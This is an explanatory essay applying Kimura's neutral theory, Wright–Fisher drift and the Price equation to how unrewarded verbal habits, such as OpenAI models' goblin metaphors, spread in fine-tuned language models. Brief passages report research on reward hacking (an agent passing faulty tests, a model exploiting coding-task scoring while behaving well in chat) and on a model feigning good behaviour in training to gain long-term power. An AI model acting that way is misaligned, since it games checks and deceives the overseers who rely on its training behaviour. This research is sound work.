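# Kimura's neutral theory and the spread of unrewarded traits in fine-tuned language models

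## What Kimura's theory says and how fine-tuning changes behaviour

The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed the neutral theory of molecular evolution in 1968. It holds that most changes in DNA and proteins spread through a species by chance, because they make almost no difference to survival or reproduction. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a general language model into a product, or one version of a product into the next. Each round changes some habits that the developers meant to change and others that nobody had in mind. Geneticists have argued for half a century about whether new forms spread by chance or because something favoured them, and the same question applies to these unplanned changes in a model's habits.

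OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. No evaluation score dropped sharply and no training metric rose suddenly, so nothing pointed to a particular change. A single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, but over several model generations the habit became hard to miss. In early testing, GPT-5.5 used goblin metaphors oddly often in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

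A lineage is a series of models like this, in which each one starts from its predecessor's weights or learns from its outputs. The habit is a trait, meaning a measurable feature of the outputs (here, the share of answers that mention a goblin), and using the metaphor or leaving it out are two variants of that trait. A phrase can first appear for almost any reason, but it is harder to explain why this one stayed and became more common through later rounds of training that could as easily have removed it. One possible explanation is selection, in which training kept or reinforced outputs with goblins more than outputs without them. Another is drift, a change in frequency that comes from random sampling alone and has no expected direction. OpenAI attributed its models' behaviour to "many small incentives", which is an explanation by selection. The rising curve alone would not have been enough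 to rule out drift, because chance also produces rising curves.

### The argument from rates

Before 1968, biologists mostly assumed that selection explained variation. In *Origins of the Neutral Theory*, Bergstrom and Lachmann describe the mid-century consensus as predominantly panselectionist, with biologists looking for an advantage behind any variation they observed. Kimura used arithmetic to argue against this assumption.

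Biochemists had begun to compare the same protein in different animals, such as haemoglobin in humans, horses, pigs, cattle and rabbits. In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, Kimura (1968) averaged over several proteins and estimated that a chain of 100 amino acids undergoes one substitution (a replacement that spreads to the whole species) about every 28 million years. Such a chain corresponds to 300 nucleotide pairs of DNA, and Kimura put the mammalian genome at about 4 billion pairs, enough for some 13 million such stretches. If all of them change at the same rate, a substitution occurs somewhere in the genome about every 2.1 years. This figure leaves out the roughly one-fifth of nucleotide changes that don't alter the amino acid, and including them brings the interval below two years. The historians Dietrich and Aronson give the result as roughly one substitution every two years.

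Kimura compared this figure with an older one. J.B.S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, had estimated that selection could replace one version of a gene with another only about once in 300 generations. Selection replaces the old version because its carriers die early or leave fewer offspring. Haldane estimated that these losses add up to about 30 times the size of the population for each replacement, so a species that can lose a tenth of its number to selection in each generation needs 300 generations. No mammal could sustain losses of that size every two years. Kimura concluded that most of the substitutions had involved almost no such losses, because the new versions were almost exactly as good as the old.

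The argument has two weaknesses. Kimura's collaborator James Crow pointed out in *Darwinian and Non-Darwinian Evolution* that it assumes all DNA evolves at the rate of haemoglobin and a few other proteins. It also relies on Haldane's cost of selection, which *Moderating the neutralist–selectionist debate* (de Jong, van Oosterhout and colleagues, 2024) lists among the invalid arguments against the selectionist view. The 1968 paper's claim that sampling accidents add up in finite populations has held up better. Biologists of the time accepted that chance mattered when a few individuals founded a new colony, but not that it mattered continually. Kimura compared this to explaining deep valleys by a great flood while refusing to believe in erosion.

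Jack Lester King and Thomas Jukes independently reached much the same conclusion and published it in *Science* in 1969 under the deliberately provocative title "Non-Darwinian Evolution". They agreed that selection could not have driven so many substitutions. According to Dietrich and Aronson, they also criticised Kimura's method for not allowing for the lethality of most mutations and for assuming that most mammalian DNA consists of structural genes. They supported their own case with many comparisons between protein and DNA sequences. Some DNA changes leave the protein identical, and others swap an amino acid in a region where many different ones will work. One reviewer of the manuscript thought the idea obviously true and therefore trivial, while another thought it plainly wrong.

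Kimura set out the theory in full in his 1983 book, *The Neutral Theory of Molecular Evolution*. In its *Preface* (1983), he named the main cause of molecular change as the "random fixation" of neutral or nearly neutral mutants. A variant is fixed when it has replaced all the others. In the *Introduction* (1983), he extends the claim to variation within a species, arguing that most molecular differences between individuals are variants on their way to fixation or loss. A selectionist would more often suppose that some advantage keeps both variants in place. Similarly, if a fine-tuned model uses a phrase in a third of its answers, that may be a temporary stage on the way to fixation or loss, or something may be keeping the phrase at that frequency.

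### Drift as repeated sampling

Drift has a definite meaning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates with an urn of coloured balls. A blindfolded person draws from the urn, so colour has no influence on which balls come out. A large sample will have nearly the same mix of colours as the urn, but a small one may not.

The Wright–Fisher model, named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and R.A. Fisher, adds reproduction. It can be illustrated with an urn of 100 balls, ten of them red. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back, and places a new ball of that colour in a second urn. After 100 draws, the second urn is the next generation, and the procedure repeats from there. On average the second urn also has ten red balls, and in about three cases out of four it has between 7 and 13. If it has 13, the third urn will have 13 on average, because each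 generation depends only on the one before it. The deviation is therefore as likely to grow as to shrink. With 10,000 balls, again 10 per cent red, the range that covers three cases out of four is only about 9.65 to 10.35 per cent, which is why drift works faster in small populations.

If no new colours enter, the process can end only with red disappearing or taking over the urn. Once red disappears, it cannot come back, because there is no red ball left to copy. Red has no advantage over the other colours, so every ball in the first urn is equally likely to be the ancestor of all the balls at the end. Red's chance of taking over is therefore its share at the start, which is ten per cent in this case.

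That last fact yields the best-known result of the theory, which Kimura (1987), in *Molecular Evolutionary Clock and the Neutral Theory*, derives in a few lines. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, so a population of N individuals has 2N copies. Let u be the probability that a copy mutates to a new neutral variant in one generation. Then 2N × u new variants appear per generation. Each starts as a single copy among 2N, and so has a chance of 1/(2N) of reaching fixation. The rate at which neutral substitutions accumulate is the product:

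2N × u × 1/(2N) = u

The rate of neutral substitution does not depend on population size. Suppose the neutral mutation rate, u, is one in 100,000 per gene copy per generation. A population of 500 has 1,000 copies and produces a new neutral variant once every 100 generations on average, and one in 1,000 of these becomes fixed. A population of 500,000 has a million copies and produces ten new variants per generation, of which one in a million becomes fixed. Both populations therefore average one substitution per 100,000 generations, although a variant that becomes fixed takes far longer to spread through the larger population. Kimura shows in the same place that when new variants are advantageous, the rate depends on population size, the size of the advantage and how often such variants arise.

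The cancellation also holds for organisms with a single copy of each gene and for those that reproduce asexually, but it requires new variants to arise in proportion to the number of copies. If each sampled output in a model lineage likewise has its own small chance of introducing a new turn of phrase, larger training sets would make each neutral quirk less likely to take over without slowing the long-run turnover of quirks. A developer could see one odd habit after another become standard at a steady pace, with nothing favouring any of them. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and estimating the pace would require a measured value of u for language models.

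The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a widely held account that treats drift and selection as kinds of process. A process is selection if the physical differences between variants are causally relevant to their success, and drift if those differences are irrelevant. Either process can bring a variant to fixation, and a favoured variant can lose through bad luck even under selection. An investigator classifying the goblins therefore has to learn what the training was sensitive to, and the final frequency of goblins is only indirect evidence of that.

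### What the theory leaves to selection

The name "neutral theory" has misled many readers. Kimura never denied adaptation. The *Introduction* of 1983 says that natural selection determines the course of adaptive evolution, but that only a minute fraction of DNA changes are adaptive. The theory also does not hold that most mutations are harmless. King and Jukes suggested in 1969 that many are harmful and that selection removes them. Kimura soon adopted this view, and de Jong and colleagues find that neutralists and selectionists have agreed on it ever since. The two camps disagree about the make-up of the changes that survive. Kimura did not mean "neutral" literally, and a later version, the nearly neutral theory, gives slightly harmful variants a large role.

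For this reason de Jong and colleagues separate the neutral theory from what they call strict neutrality, the assumption that there is no selection at all. Strict neutrality is a null model, so it can be used as a baseline for calculation without being believed. This distinction determines what can be applied to language models. Kimura's empirical claim that most molecular substitutions are neutral rests on evidence about proteins and DNA, and it gives no reason to think that most quirks of a chatbot are neutral too. But the mathematics of drift applies wherever variants are copied by random sampling, and investigators can use it to estimate how much change to expect from drift before looking for another cause.

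Kimura also made the theory for molecules, whereas a persona is a visible trait, and this is the most serious obstacle to applying the theory directly to language models. A DNA change can be neutral because the genetic code is redundant and much of a protein is filler around a small active centre. The theory's founders agreed with Darwin about visible traits. King and Jukes wrote that selection drives change at the "morphological, functional and behavioural levels", and Kimura said much the same of form and function in 1976. In a language model, the counterpart of a silent mutation would be a change in the weights that leaves the text unchanged. A goblin metaphor does change the text, so every human grader and automatic scorer can respond to it.

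Late in life Kimura changed his view, and in a 1991 paper quoted by de Jong and colleagues he held that even among visible traits many changes must be so nearly neutral that "random drift plays a significant role", especially in traits that vary by degree. The review *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* still calls the extent of neutral evolution in visible traits poorly understood. Visible traits can therefore spread by drift, but their visibility removes the main reason to expect it in advance, so anyone who calls a persona shift neutral has to show that training neither favoured nor disfavoured it. Neutral here means making no difference to what training keeps or reinforces, so a neutral trait can still annoy every user.

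### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine that distribution, so a verbal habit is a pattern in these probabilities. When developers copy the weights to begin the next version, they copy the habit too, and it persists until an update changes it. This differs from the urn, where every generation is a fresh draw. Developers change the weights in four main ways, and chance and selection enter each at different points.

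In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with example answers written by people or other models. Training then raises the probability of those answers, token by token. It doesn't score their quality separately, so the model learns whatever the examples contain, including phrases that their writers never noticed. If goblins appear in 2 per cent of the examples and in 1 per cent of the model's own answers to similar prompts, training will tend to push the rate up. The increase is due to selection if editors chose the examples because they liked whimsical answers, and to drift if goblins were over-represented only because the set was a small random sample.

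In preference optimisation, a person or a model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The grader judges each answer as a whole, so a metaphor can become more common either because the grader liked it or because it happened to appear in answers chosen for their accuracy.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training and receives a score for each. The score may come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human preferences, or from an automatic check such as running the code the model wrote. Updates make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The model learns only from the answers it samples, so a phrase that never appears in them is not directly reinforced. A phrase that appears by chance in a few high-scoring answers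 can become more common even if it didn't affect their scores.

The fourth way is to train a model on text from another model, often its predecessor. Developers may use all of this text or keep only the best answers, which adds a step of selection. Unfiltered reuse is the closest industry practice to the urn. The new model is trained on a finite sample of the old model's output, and any variant that is over-represented in the sample by chance starts the next round at a higher frequency.

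Commercial models usually go through several of these procedures, some more than once. A trait may therefore enter a lineage by drift at one stage and spread by selection at the next.

### Applications to language models so far

Researchers have applied Kimura's theory to fine-tuning only recently and mostly piecemeal. Their work is most exact for the reuse of model outputs, which resembles Wright–Fisher sampling closely enough to allow mathematical proofs.

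*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) studies n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. In each round, a model is fitted to a body of text and its output replaces some of the documents. In the simplest case, where the model uses only the frequency of each word and its output replaces the whole corpus every round, the process is exactly Wright–Fisher drift. Rare words can disappear by chance, even though nothing selects against them. A word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M sampled words with probability (1 − p)^M, so a word that makes up one in a thousand has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a batch of a thousand. If that batch is the whole new corpus, the word cannot return unless the model gives unseen words a small probability. The proof covers a very simple kind of model, and large neural networks reproduce their training text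 less faithfully.

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) addresses that difficulty. It treats the sample on which a new model trains as the Wright–Fisher population, then measures how far trained networks depart from pure resampling. They depart from it because they add approximation error, noise from the training procedure and biases of their own. The paper proposes describing a real learner as Wright–Fisher sampling plus a bias that has a direction and a measurable size. This differs considerably from Kimura's theory, in which a neutral variant has no expected direction. A neutral variant in a model lineage may have one because the copying itself is biased.

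An experiment on eight open models gives an idea of how strong such a lean can be. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, retrained the models from their base weights for five generations on a shared pool of one another's text. The models moved together towards a style with fewer function words, such as "the" and "of". When one model, Phi-2, wrote 90 per cent of the pool, the group fell about two and a half generations behind, and this delay accounted for more of the difference than any change of direction did. The models also moved more slowly along the same route when human text made up a quarter or half of the pool. Liu and Han call the movement "drift" in the everyday sense of gradual change, but the word fits badly in Kimura's sense. Chance could explain why models move together within one run, because they share the pool's sampling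 accidents, but it gives no reason to expect separate runs with different mixtures to follow the same route.

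## Defining the trait, the population and the reward

Liu and Han's everyday use of "drift" is common in writing about AI, and it makes claims about chance hard to interpret. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, for example, discuss an "Alignment Drift Hypothesis", which holds that an AI system that starts out aligned with its developers' aims generally becomes misaligned after enough modifications. They liken the effect to a tiny extra term in the training objective that encourages misalignment. In Kimura's vocabulary, such a term would be selection. Mathematicians who study random processes also use "drift" for the predictable part of a change, and call the random part "diffusion".

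Biologists have also disagreed about what "drift" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sewall Wright at one time also counted fluctuations in mutation, migration and selection as drift. The biologists Cain and Currey objected that this grouped processes that researchers need to distinguish, and Wright later adopted their narrower term, "sampling drift".

The same problem affects a very large study of model lineages. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and traced which ones descend from which. They use "drift" to mean that changes between parent and child go overwhelmingly one way. Models drift towards English in this sense. The large base models tend to list many languages, while their descendants list one or a few, and English is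 by far the most common. Licences show a similar pattern. The researchers arranged the 20 most common licences in an order that agreed with 132 of the 140 directions of change they observed. If the changes had been random, no order could have matched much more than half. Kimura's drift has no expected direction, so these results are evidence against it.

A comparison of siblings supports the same conclusion. On average, the descriptions of two models with the same parent were more similar to each other than to the parent's. If the changes were random, siblings would differ more from each other than from the parent, because the differences between them would include both siblings' changes. Laufer and colleagues infer that the changes have a direction and suggest that demand for English-language products explains the language trend. Their data come from the labels that developers attach to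 models, so a model labelled as English-only may still answer in French. But the same reasoning applies to behaviour. If several models fine-tuned from one parent all acquire a habit that the parent lacked, the most likely explanation is something they have in common, such as their data or their reward.

### Choosing what to count

An investigator has to define the trait before asking why it spread. In the goblin case, the trait could be the word "goblin", any creature metaphor, or a whimsical tone in general, and the answer may depend on which definition the investigator chooses. Suppose graders enjoy creature metaphors but don't mind which creature appears. Training then selects for creature metaphors but is neutral between goblins and gremlins. The graders' taste would explain why creature metaphors spread, but goblins might have become more common than gremlins only by luck.

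The unit of measurement also matters. If a model mentions a goblin once in every 10,000 words and its answers grow from 200 words to 400, the share of answers with a goblin roughly doubles, from 2 to 4 per cent, even though the rate per word hasn't changed. Comparisons between versions therefore need the same prompts, the same sampling settings and a measure that adjusts for length.

### Three kinds of population

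Drift and selection are both changes in a population, and fine-tuning offers at least three things that could count as one.

| Population | Variants | Copying | Mutation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses sampled during training | Responses with and without the trait | An update makes reinforced responses more probable, and the model samples again | Sampling yields wording that earlier responses lacked | Scores or preferences determine which responses training reinforces |
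| Examples passed to the next model | Examples with and without the trait | The next model learns from the examples and writes similar text | The next model introduces errors and new wording | Editors or filters keep some examples and drop others |
| Models that developers keep and build on | Models with more or less of the trait | Developers copy the weights | Further fine-tuning changes the copy | Developers choose which version to release or train further |

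These populations differ greatly in size. A training run may sample millions of responses, but a developer may choose the next release from only five candidates, where chance affects the outcome far more. They also differ in how accurately traits are copied. Weights are copied exactly, so if a candidate is chosen because it writes the best code, the next version also gets its verbal tics. A model that learns from examples reproduces those examples only approximately.

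The same trait can also fare differently in different populations. Graders may reward flattery in individual responses while developers reject the candidate models that flatter most. A claim that a trait drifted or was selected is therefore incomplete unless the population is specified. The choice of population also determines which numbers go into any calculation of chance.

A habit can also spread without training. If every copy of a deployed model reads from and writes to a shared memory, a phrase stored there can influence all of them while the weights stay the same. An investigator should rule this out before attributing the habit to training.

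### Three meanings of "not rewarded"

Developers who say they never rewarded a habit may mean that they didn't intend it, that the reward signal didn't favour it, or that nothing favoured it in the setting where people noticed it. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Reward signals often favour behaviour that nobody intended. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. If some of the tests are faulty, the agent gets more reward by passing those too, even though its developers would rather it didn't. Training reinforces passing the faulty tests, so this behaviour isn't neutral even though it is unintended.

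The setting matters because one set of weights produces all of a model's answers. OpenAI noticed the goblins in its coding tool, but the habit could have carried over from casual conversation, if mentioning goblins raised the reward there and had no effect on the reward for coding. Someone who checked only the coding reward would then wrongly conclude that the trait was neutral. Habits can also stay confined to the setting in which they were trained. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model, studied by researchers at Anthropic, that exploits flaws in the scoring of coding tasks but behaves well in chat.

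Whether a trait is neutral depends only on the signal across all of training. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't score answers, so saying that nobody rewarded the trait is true but uninformative. The investigator has to look at the choice of examples instead.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Even when training keeps responses with a trait more often than responses without it, the trait may not be the reason. In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober introduced two terms that distinguish a trait's association with success from its causing that success. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) says there is selection *of* a trait when individuals with it are fitter on average than individuals without it, and selection *for* a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

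Sober's illustration is a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. All the round marbles are red, and all the square ones are some other colour. Only red marbles fall through, so there is selection of red marbles, but the selection is for roundness, because a round green marble would also have fallen through.

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* that natural selection cannot favour one of two traits that always occur together. For example, every heart that pumps blood also makes a thumping noise. Sober (2010) replied in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* that selection for a trait is a causal matter, and that experiments can separate causes that normally occur together. A drinker can find out whether the whisky or the ice is making him tipsy by trying each without the other. Similarly, geneticists can disable each of two linked genes separately.

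The equivalent for a language model is to score the same answer with and without its mention of a goblin. Developers who still have the reward model are better placed than most biologists, because they can use it to score any answer they like. If the scores came from human graders, developers can only ask new graders and hope that their tastes are similar to those of the original ones.

Sober also describes two ways a useless trait can spread along with a useful one. A single gene may have two effects, or two genes may lie so close together on a chromosome that offspring usually inherit both. Each mechanism has a plausible counterpart in a language model. One change to the weights might make answers more playful and also make them mention goblins more often. The metaphor that happens to appear in answers chosen for their accuracy resembles the linked genes.

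### Dividing a change with the Price equation

The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to which individuals succeed and a part due to imperfect copying. In the form given by Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, it reads:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

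For a verbal habit, z is 1 for a response that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, so the average of z is the share of responses with the trait. The relative fitness, w, is the rate at which training keeps responses of that kind, divided by the average rate. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if training keeps responses with the trait more often than the rest. Δz is the difference in z between a kept response and the response the next model produces in its place, and E stands for the average. Nobody can actually pair responses from two models this way, but the equation requires only the average difference.

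Suppose a model writes 100 responses and 20 of them contain a goblin. A filter keeps 60 per cent of those 20, which makes 12, and 50 per cent of the other 80, which makes 40. Goblins now appear in 12 of the 52 remaining responses, or 23.1 per cent. The next model trains on these 52 and mentions goblins in 21 per cent of its responses.

The average rate of keeping is 52 per cent, so w is 0.60/0.52 = 1.154 for responses with a goblin and 0.50/0.52 = 0.962 for the rest. With a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance is the share with the trait, times the share without it, times the difference in w:

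0.2 × 0.8 × (1.154 − 0.962) = 0.031

Filtering therefore added 3.1 percentage points. Copying then removed 2.1, from 23.1 to 21, for a net rise of one point. Someone who compared only the two models would see just the net rise and might dismiss it, although it combines two larger changes. The selection coefficient is the proportional advantage of one variant over another in a single round. Here it is 0.2, or 20 per cent, because the filter kept goblin responses at 1.2 times the rate of other responses.

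Frank stresses that the equation is only a notational description of change. It holds whatever the cause, so it cannot be used to identify the cause. The 3.1 points could have come from a filter that favoured goblins, one that favoured jokes that often involved goblins, or one that chose responses at random. A random choice of 52 of the 100 responses would include at least 12 of the 20 goblin responses about 30 per cent of the time. The loss in copying is just as ambiguous. The new model might have dropped 9 per cent of the goblins and added none, or dropped 19 per cent and added goblins to 3 per cent of the other answers.

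The equation does help to identify which term a change belongs to. The trend towards English on Hugging Face is a difference between parents and their children, so it belongs to the copying term. English-only models might also have more descendants than multilingual ones, which would add to the covariance, but comparing parents with their children cannot show whether they do.

### Five possible causes

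A trait that nobody meant to reward can spread for five reasons, and several may operate at once. Under selection, training keeps or reinforces outputs because they have the trait. In hitchhiking, the trait is tied to something else that training favours, as red was tied to roundness. Transmission bias is a systematic change in copying, which occurs when a model that learns from outputs shifts them towards what it already tends to produce. In the worked example, a preference for plainer language could have lowered the rate from 23.1 to 21 per cent.

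Self-reinforcement occurs when a variant spreads because it is already more common than others that earn the same reward. In reinforcement learning, a phrase the model uses often gets more chances to be reinforced than an equally good phrase it rarely uses. Biologists would normally call an advantage that depends on frequency a form of selection because, as Jeler explains in *Two kinds of drift?*, being rare or common depends on the inherited features of the individuals in the population and can change how many offspring they leave. A separate name is still useful for model habits, because a developer who checks whether the reward favors one of the phrases will find that it doesn't.

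Drift is the fifth cause, and Jeler divides it into two kinds. In one, the accident has nothing to do with the trait, as when cows in a pasture step on more yellow snails than brown ones for reasons unrelated to colour. Goblins could spread this way if they happened to appear in answers to easy questions, which score well anyway. In the other kind, the trait affects success, but only by changing the odds. A grader who prefers plain answers 60 per cent of the time may still choose an answer with a goblin five times running. Evidence of luck therefore doesn't show that the trait was neutral.

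In the Price equation, selection and hitchhiking contribute to the covariance term, and transmission bias to the copying term. Drift and self-reinforcement can affect either term, depending on where in the process they occur.

### The behavioural selection model and its priors

Mallen and Shlegeris apply the idea of selection to cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that influence its actions. One example is a circuit that makes an AI reach for rubbish when it sees some. A pattern has influence to the extent that the model would act differently without it, and it is "selected" when its influence grows. To predict which patterns will end up in control, they draw a causal graph from the model's actions, through the reward, to influence in the finished model. They then ask how much the actions a pattern produces increase that pattern's own influence.

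Several quite different motivations can do equally well in training. A model might seek reward for its own sake, it might want long-term power and behave well in training to get it, or it might have a patchwork of narrow habits that together earn full reward. If these motivations all produce the same behaviour, reward does not favour one over another. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore add what they call implicit priors, a catch-all for everything besides selection on behaviour. These include habits from pretraining, the model's initial training on a huge body of text, and tendencies towards patterns that take fewer parameters to represent or less reasoning to carry out. They think that many current models finish reinforcement learning without certain forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, simply because the models never tried them.

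This matters for the comparison with Kimura because it means that equal reward doesn't imply drift. Two phrases can earn the same score while pretraining makes one much easier for the model to adopt. That bias has a direction, and it should be similar each time developers repeat the training. Anthropic describes a related possibility in its persona selection model, which treats the assistant as one of many characters that a language model learns to simulate in pretraining. One of these characters might like goblins, and training for a playful assistant could then bring out that character, including its liking for goblins, without rewarding the liking itself.

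The model also includes developers, who test a system before releasing it and change the training if they dislike what they find. Their changes can select against traits that the reward favors. An AI that cares only about reward should do well in training, but developers can expose it by offering a high reward for something harmful. They are less likely to remove a harmless verbal habit, because few tests look for one.

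Chance, however, has no clear place in Mallen and Shlegeris's model. A pattern counts as selected whenever its influence grows, even if the growth came from a lucky run of early batches. They accept that their approach won't help much if early accidents determine what a language model tries later, a possibility they find somewhat plausible. Their model is therefore better for listing what training could have favoured than for deciding whether training favoured anything.

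### Whether training has a population at all

Natural selection needs a population of varying individuals, some of which leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent, which all the usual kinds of fine-tuning use, adjusts a single set of weights step by step to improve the training objective. Since there is no population of weights to select from, critics reasonably ask whether words like "selection" and "drift" mean anything in fine-tuning.

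One mathematical reply comes from Frank, who uses the Price equation to derive a general formula for learning. In it, each change in a model's parameters is the sum of a push towards better performance (rescaled to suit the shape of the problem), a bias and random noise. He starts with a population of parameter settings and shrinks their spread around the average. The formula still holds in the limit, where only one setting remains. Frank also calls stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random batch of examples, a "quasi-population method", because it averages over the batch. But a shared formula doesn't show that the noise in training behaves like genetic drift.

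Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, criticises Frank on this point, because Frank adds the noise to complete the formula and doesn't derive it from any account of drift. Grimmer proves that stochastic gradient descent does become a faithful simulation of asexual evolution if one adds noise of a particular kind. To a first approximation, the covariance W of that noise must satisfy

W = μ²I − (V′ − V)

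where μ is the typical size of a mutation, I is the identity matrix (so mutations are equally likely in every direction), and V and V′ are the covariances of the simulated sub-population before and after the step. The noise in ordinary training comes from the accident of which examples fall into each batch, and nothing makes it obey this rule. Adam, a widely used optimiser, needs a change to its momentum term as well. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, had already shown that one class of evolutionary algorithms becomes equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in a limiting case, but Grimmer points out that their result covers only the basic version. None of these proofs would justify applying Kimura's formulas to the weights of a commercial model.

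The objection is therefore right about the weights, but it doesn't apply to the populations in the table. Reinforcement learning samples many responses and reinforces some more than others, and developers discard examples and whole models. Inheritance works differently, at least for responses. A response has no offspring of its own. Reinforcing it changes the shared weights, which produce all later responses, so it can alter the answers to unrelated prompts. The weights can also preserve a habit that happens to be missing from a batch, which the urn cannot do. The urn's formulas assume faithful copying, so anyone who applies them to responses has to measure how closely the next round of responses resembles the sample used to train the model.

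## Calculating what chance alone would do

The neutral baseline is the change in a model's habit that random sampling alone would produce. It is easiest to calculate when developers train a model on its own outputs, because they know how many outputs went into each batch. Sampling noise also changes habits in reinforcement learning, but the updates follow different rules, so the baseline needs a separate calculation.

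Søren Riis of Queen Mary University of London gives the formulas in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*. Let p be the share of outputs that have the trait, and assume that the model reproduces whatever share it finds in its training text. In each round, developers replace a fraction a of that text with M new outputs, drawn independently from the current model. If K of the M outputs have the trait, the next frequency is

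(1 − a) × p + a × K/M

On average K/M equals p, so the expected frequency stays the same. The variance around it is

a² × p(1 − p)/M

and the square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is the size of a typical change in one round. As with the rare word, the chance that no output in the batch has the trait is (1 − p)^M.

Suppose goblins appear in 2 per cent of outputs and developers replace all the text, so a = 1. With 100 examples, the typical change is the square root of 0.02 × 0.98/100, or 1.4 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a rise from 2 to 3 per cent. With 100,000 examples, the typical change is 0.04 points, and the same rise would be more than 20 times as large.

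The standard deviation is a poor guide when a batch should contain only a few examples of the trait. If a batch of 100 contains two goblins on average, the exact binomial probabilities are 13 per cent for none and 14 per cent for four or more. Under pure drift, the trait is therefore about as likely to at least double in one round as it is to disappear.

Replacing only half of the text halves the typical change, from 1.4 points to 0.7, if the half the developers keep has exactly the old share of goblins. Riis drops that condition in the paper's appendix, where the whole corpus has M items, and both which items stay and what the new ones contain depend on chance. The variance is then a(2 − a) × p(1 − p)/M, and replacing half of a 100-example corpus typically moves the frequency by about 1.2 points.

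Measurement also adds error. If an investigator samples 1,000 answers from a model with a true rate of 2 per cent, the measured rate will typically be off by 0.44 percentage points, and the difference between two such measurements will be off by about 0.6. This error comes from sampling the answers, not from any change in the models, but it would hide the 0.04 points of drift in a lineage that trains on 100,000 examples. Any comparison of two versions has to allow for both drift and measurement error.

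### Changes over many rounds

Random changes partly cancel, so the typical total change grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Ten rounds with 100 examples each typically move a 2 per cent habit by about 4.3 percentage points, while ten rounds with 100,000 examples each move it by about 0.14 points. Because the frequency can't fall below zero, with small batches most lineages lose the habit and a few end up well above 2 per cent.

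Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, derive a simple approximation for the loss. With N samples per round, the chance that a variant has disappeared by round t is

e^(−2Np/t)

A habit that appears in 2 per cent of outputs has a 45 per cent chance of disappearing within ten rounds if each round uses 200 examples, but only a 2 per cent chance if each uses 1,000. To test the formula on a neural network, Benati and colleagues trained a small network to predict sequences with 30 possible states. They then retrained it repeatedly on its own predictions, using 100,000 samples per round, until one state disappeared. Across 100 random seeds, which took 31,054 training runs in total, the first state disappeared after 311 rounds on average, and the spread of times closely matched the formula's prediction.

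Other networks match the predictions of drift less closely. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* ran several through a similar loop. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster than predicted. The sequences in Benati and colleagues' test had only 30 states and plenty of data for each, which may be why their network copied so accurately. A language model learning a rare turn of phrase has few examples of it, so its copying bias could outweigh the sampling noise.

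Phrases disappear more easily than words. Riis fitted models that predict each word from the previous two to the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, then replaced each corpus with the model's own output 12 times. Between 41 and 47 per cent of the different words in the originals survived, but only 17 to 21 per cent of the three-word sequences did. The Doyle corpus has four million words but still lost half of its vocabulary, because most of its different words are rare. When three-quarters of the text stayed in place each round, at least 82 per cent of the words survived in each corpus. Chance mostly removes rare habits, so a rare habit that keeps growing from version to version is an exception.

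Most training sets also include fresh human writing, which changes the baseline. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* treats this writing as the counterpart of immigration. If m human examples join a much larger number of model outputs in each round, diversity (the chance that two random draws differ) settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the human text. One human example per round preserves two-thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95 per cent, however many model outputs accompany them. No variant can stay fixed permanently, because human writers keep reintroducing the alternatives.

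Adding human text also shifts the expected frequency. If a tenth of the examples in each round are new human answers without goblins, the expected share of goblins falls by a tenth each round, from 2 per cent to 0.7 per cent after ten rounds. A habit that stayed at 2 per cent would then need an explanation, even though its frequency had not changed.

### The chance of taking over

Without fresh text, a neutral variant's chance of fixation equals its starting frequency, as in the urn. Riis proves that this holds whatever fraction of the text developers replace. Replacing less of it only slows the process.

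Selection changes the odds, and geneticists had a formula for this before the neutral theory existed. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, treated a variant's frequency as a quantity that moves in many small random steps. At frequency x, a selection coefficient of s raises the frequency by about s × x(1 − x) per generation, while sampling N copies adds a variance of x(1 − x)/N. The outcome depends on the ratio between them, in which x(1 − x) cancels and only N × s remains. For a population with one copy of each gene, which is the closest match to a set of model outputs, the result is

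chance of fixation = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where p is the starting frequency. For paired genes, the 2 becomes a 4. As s approaches zero, the formula reduces to p.

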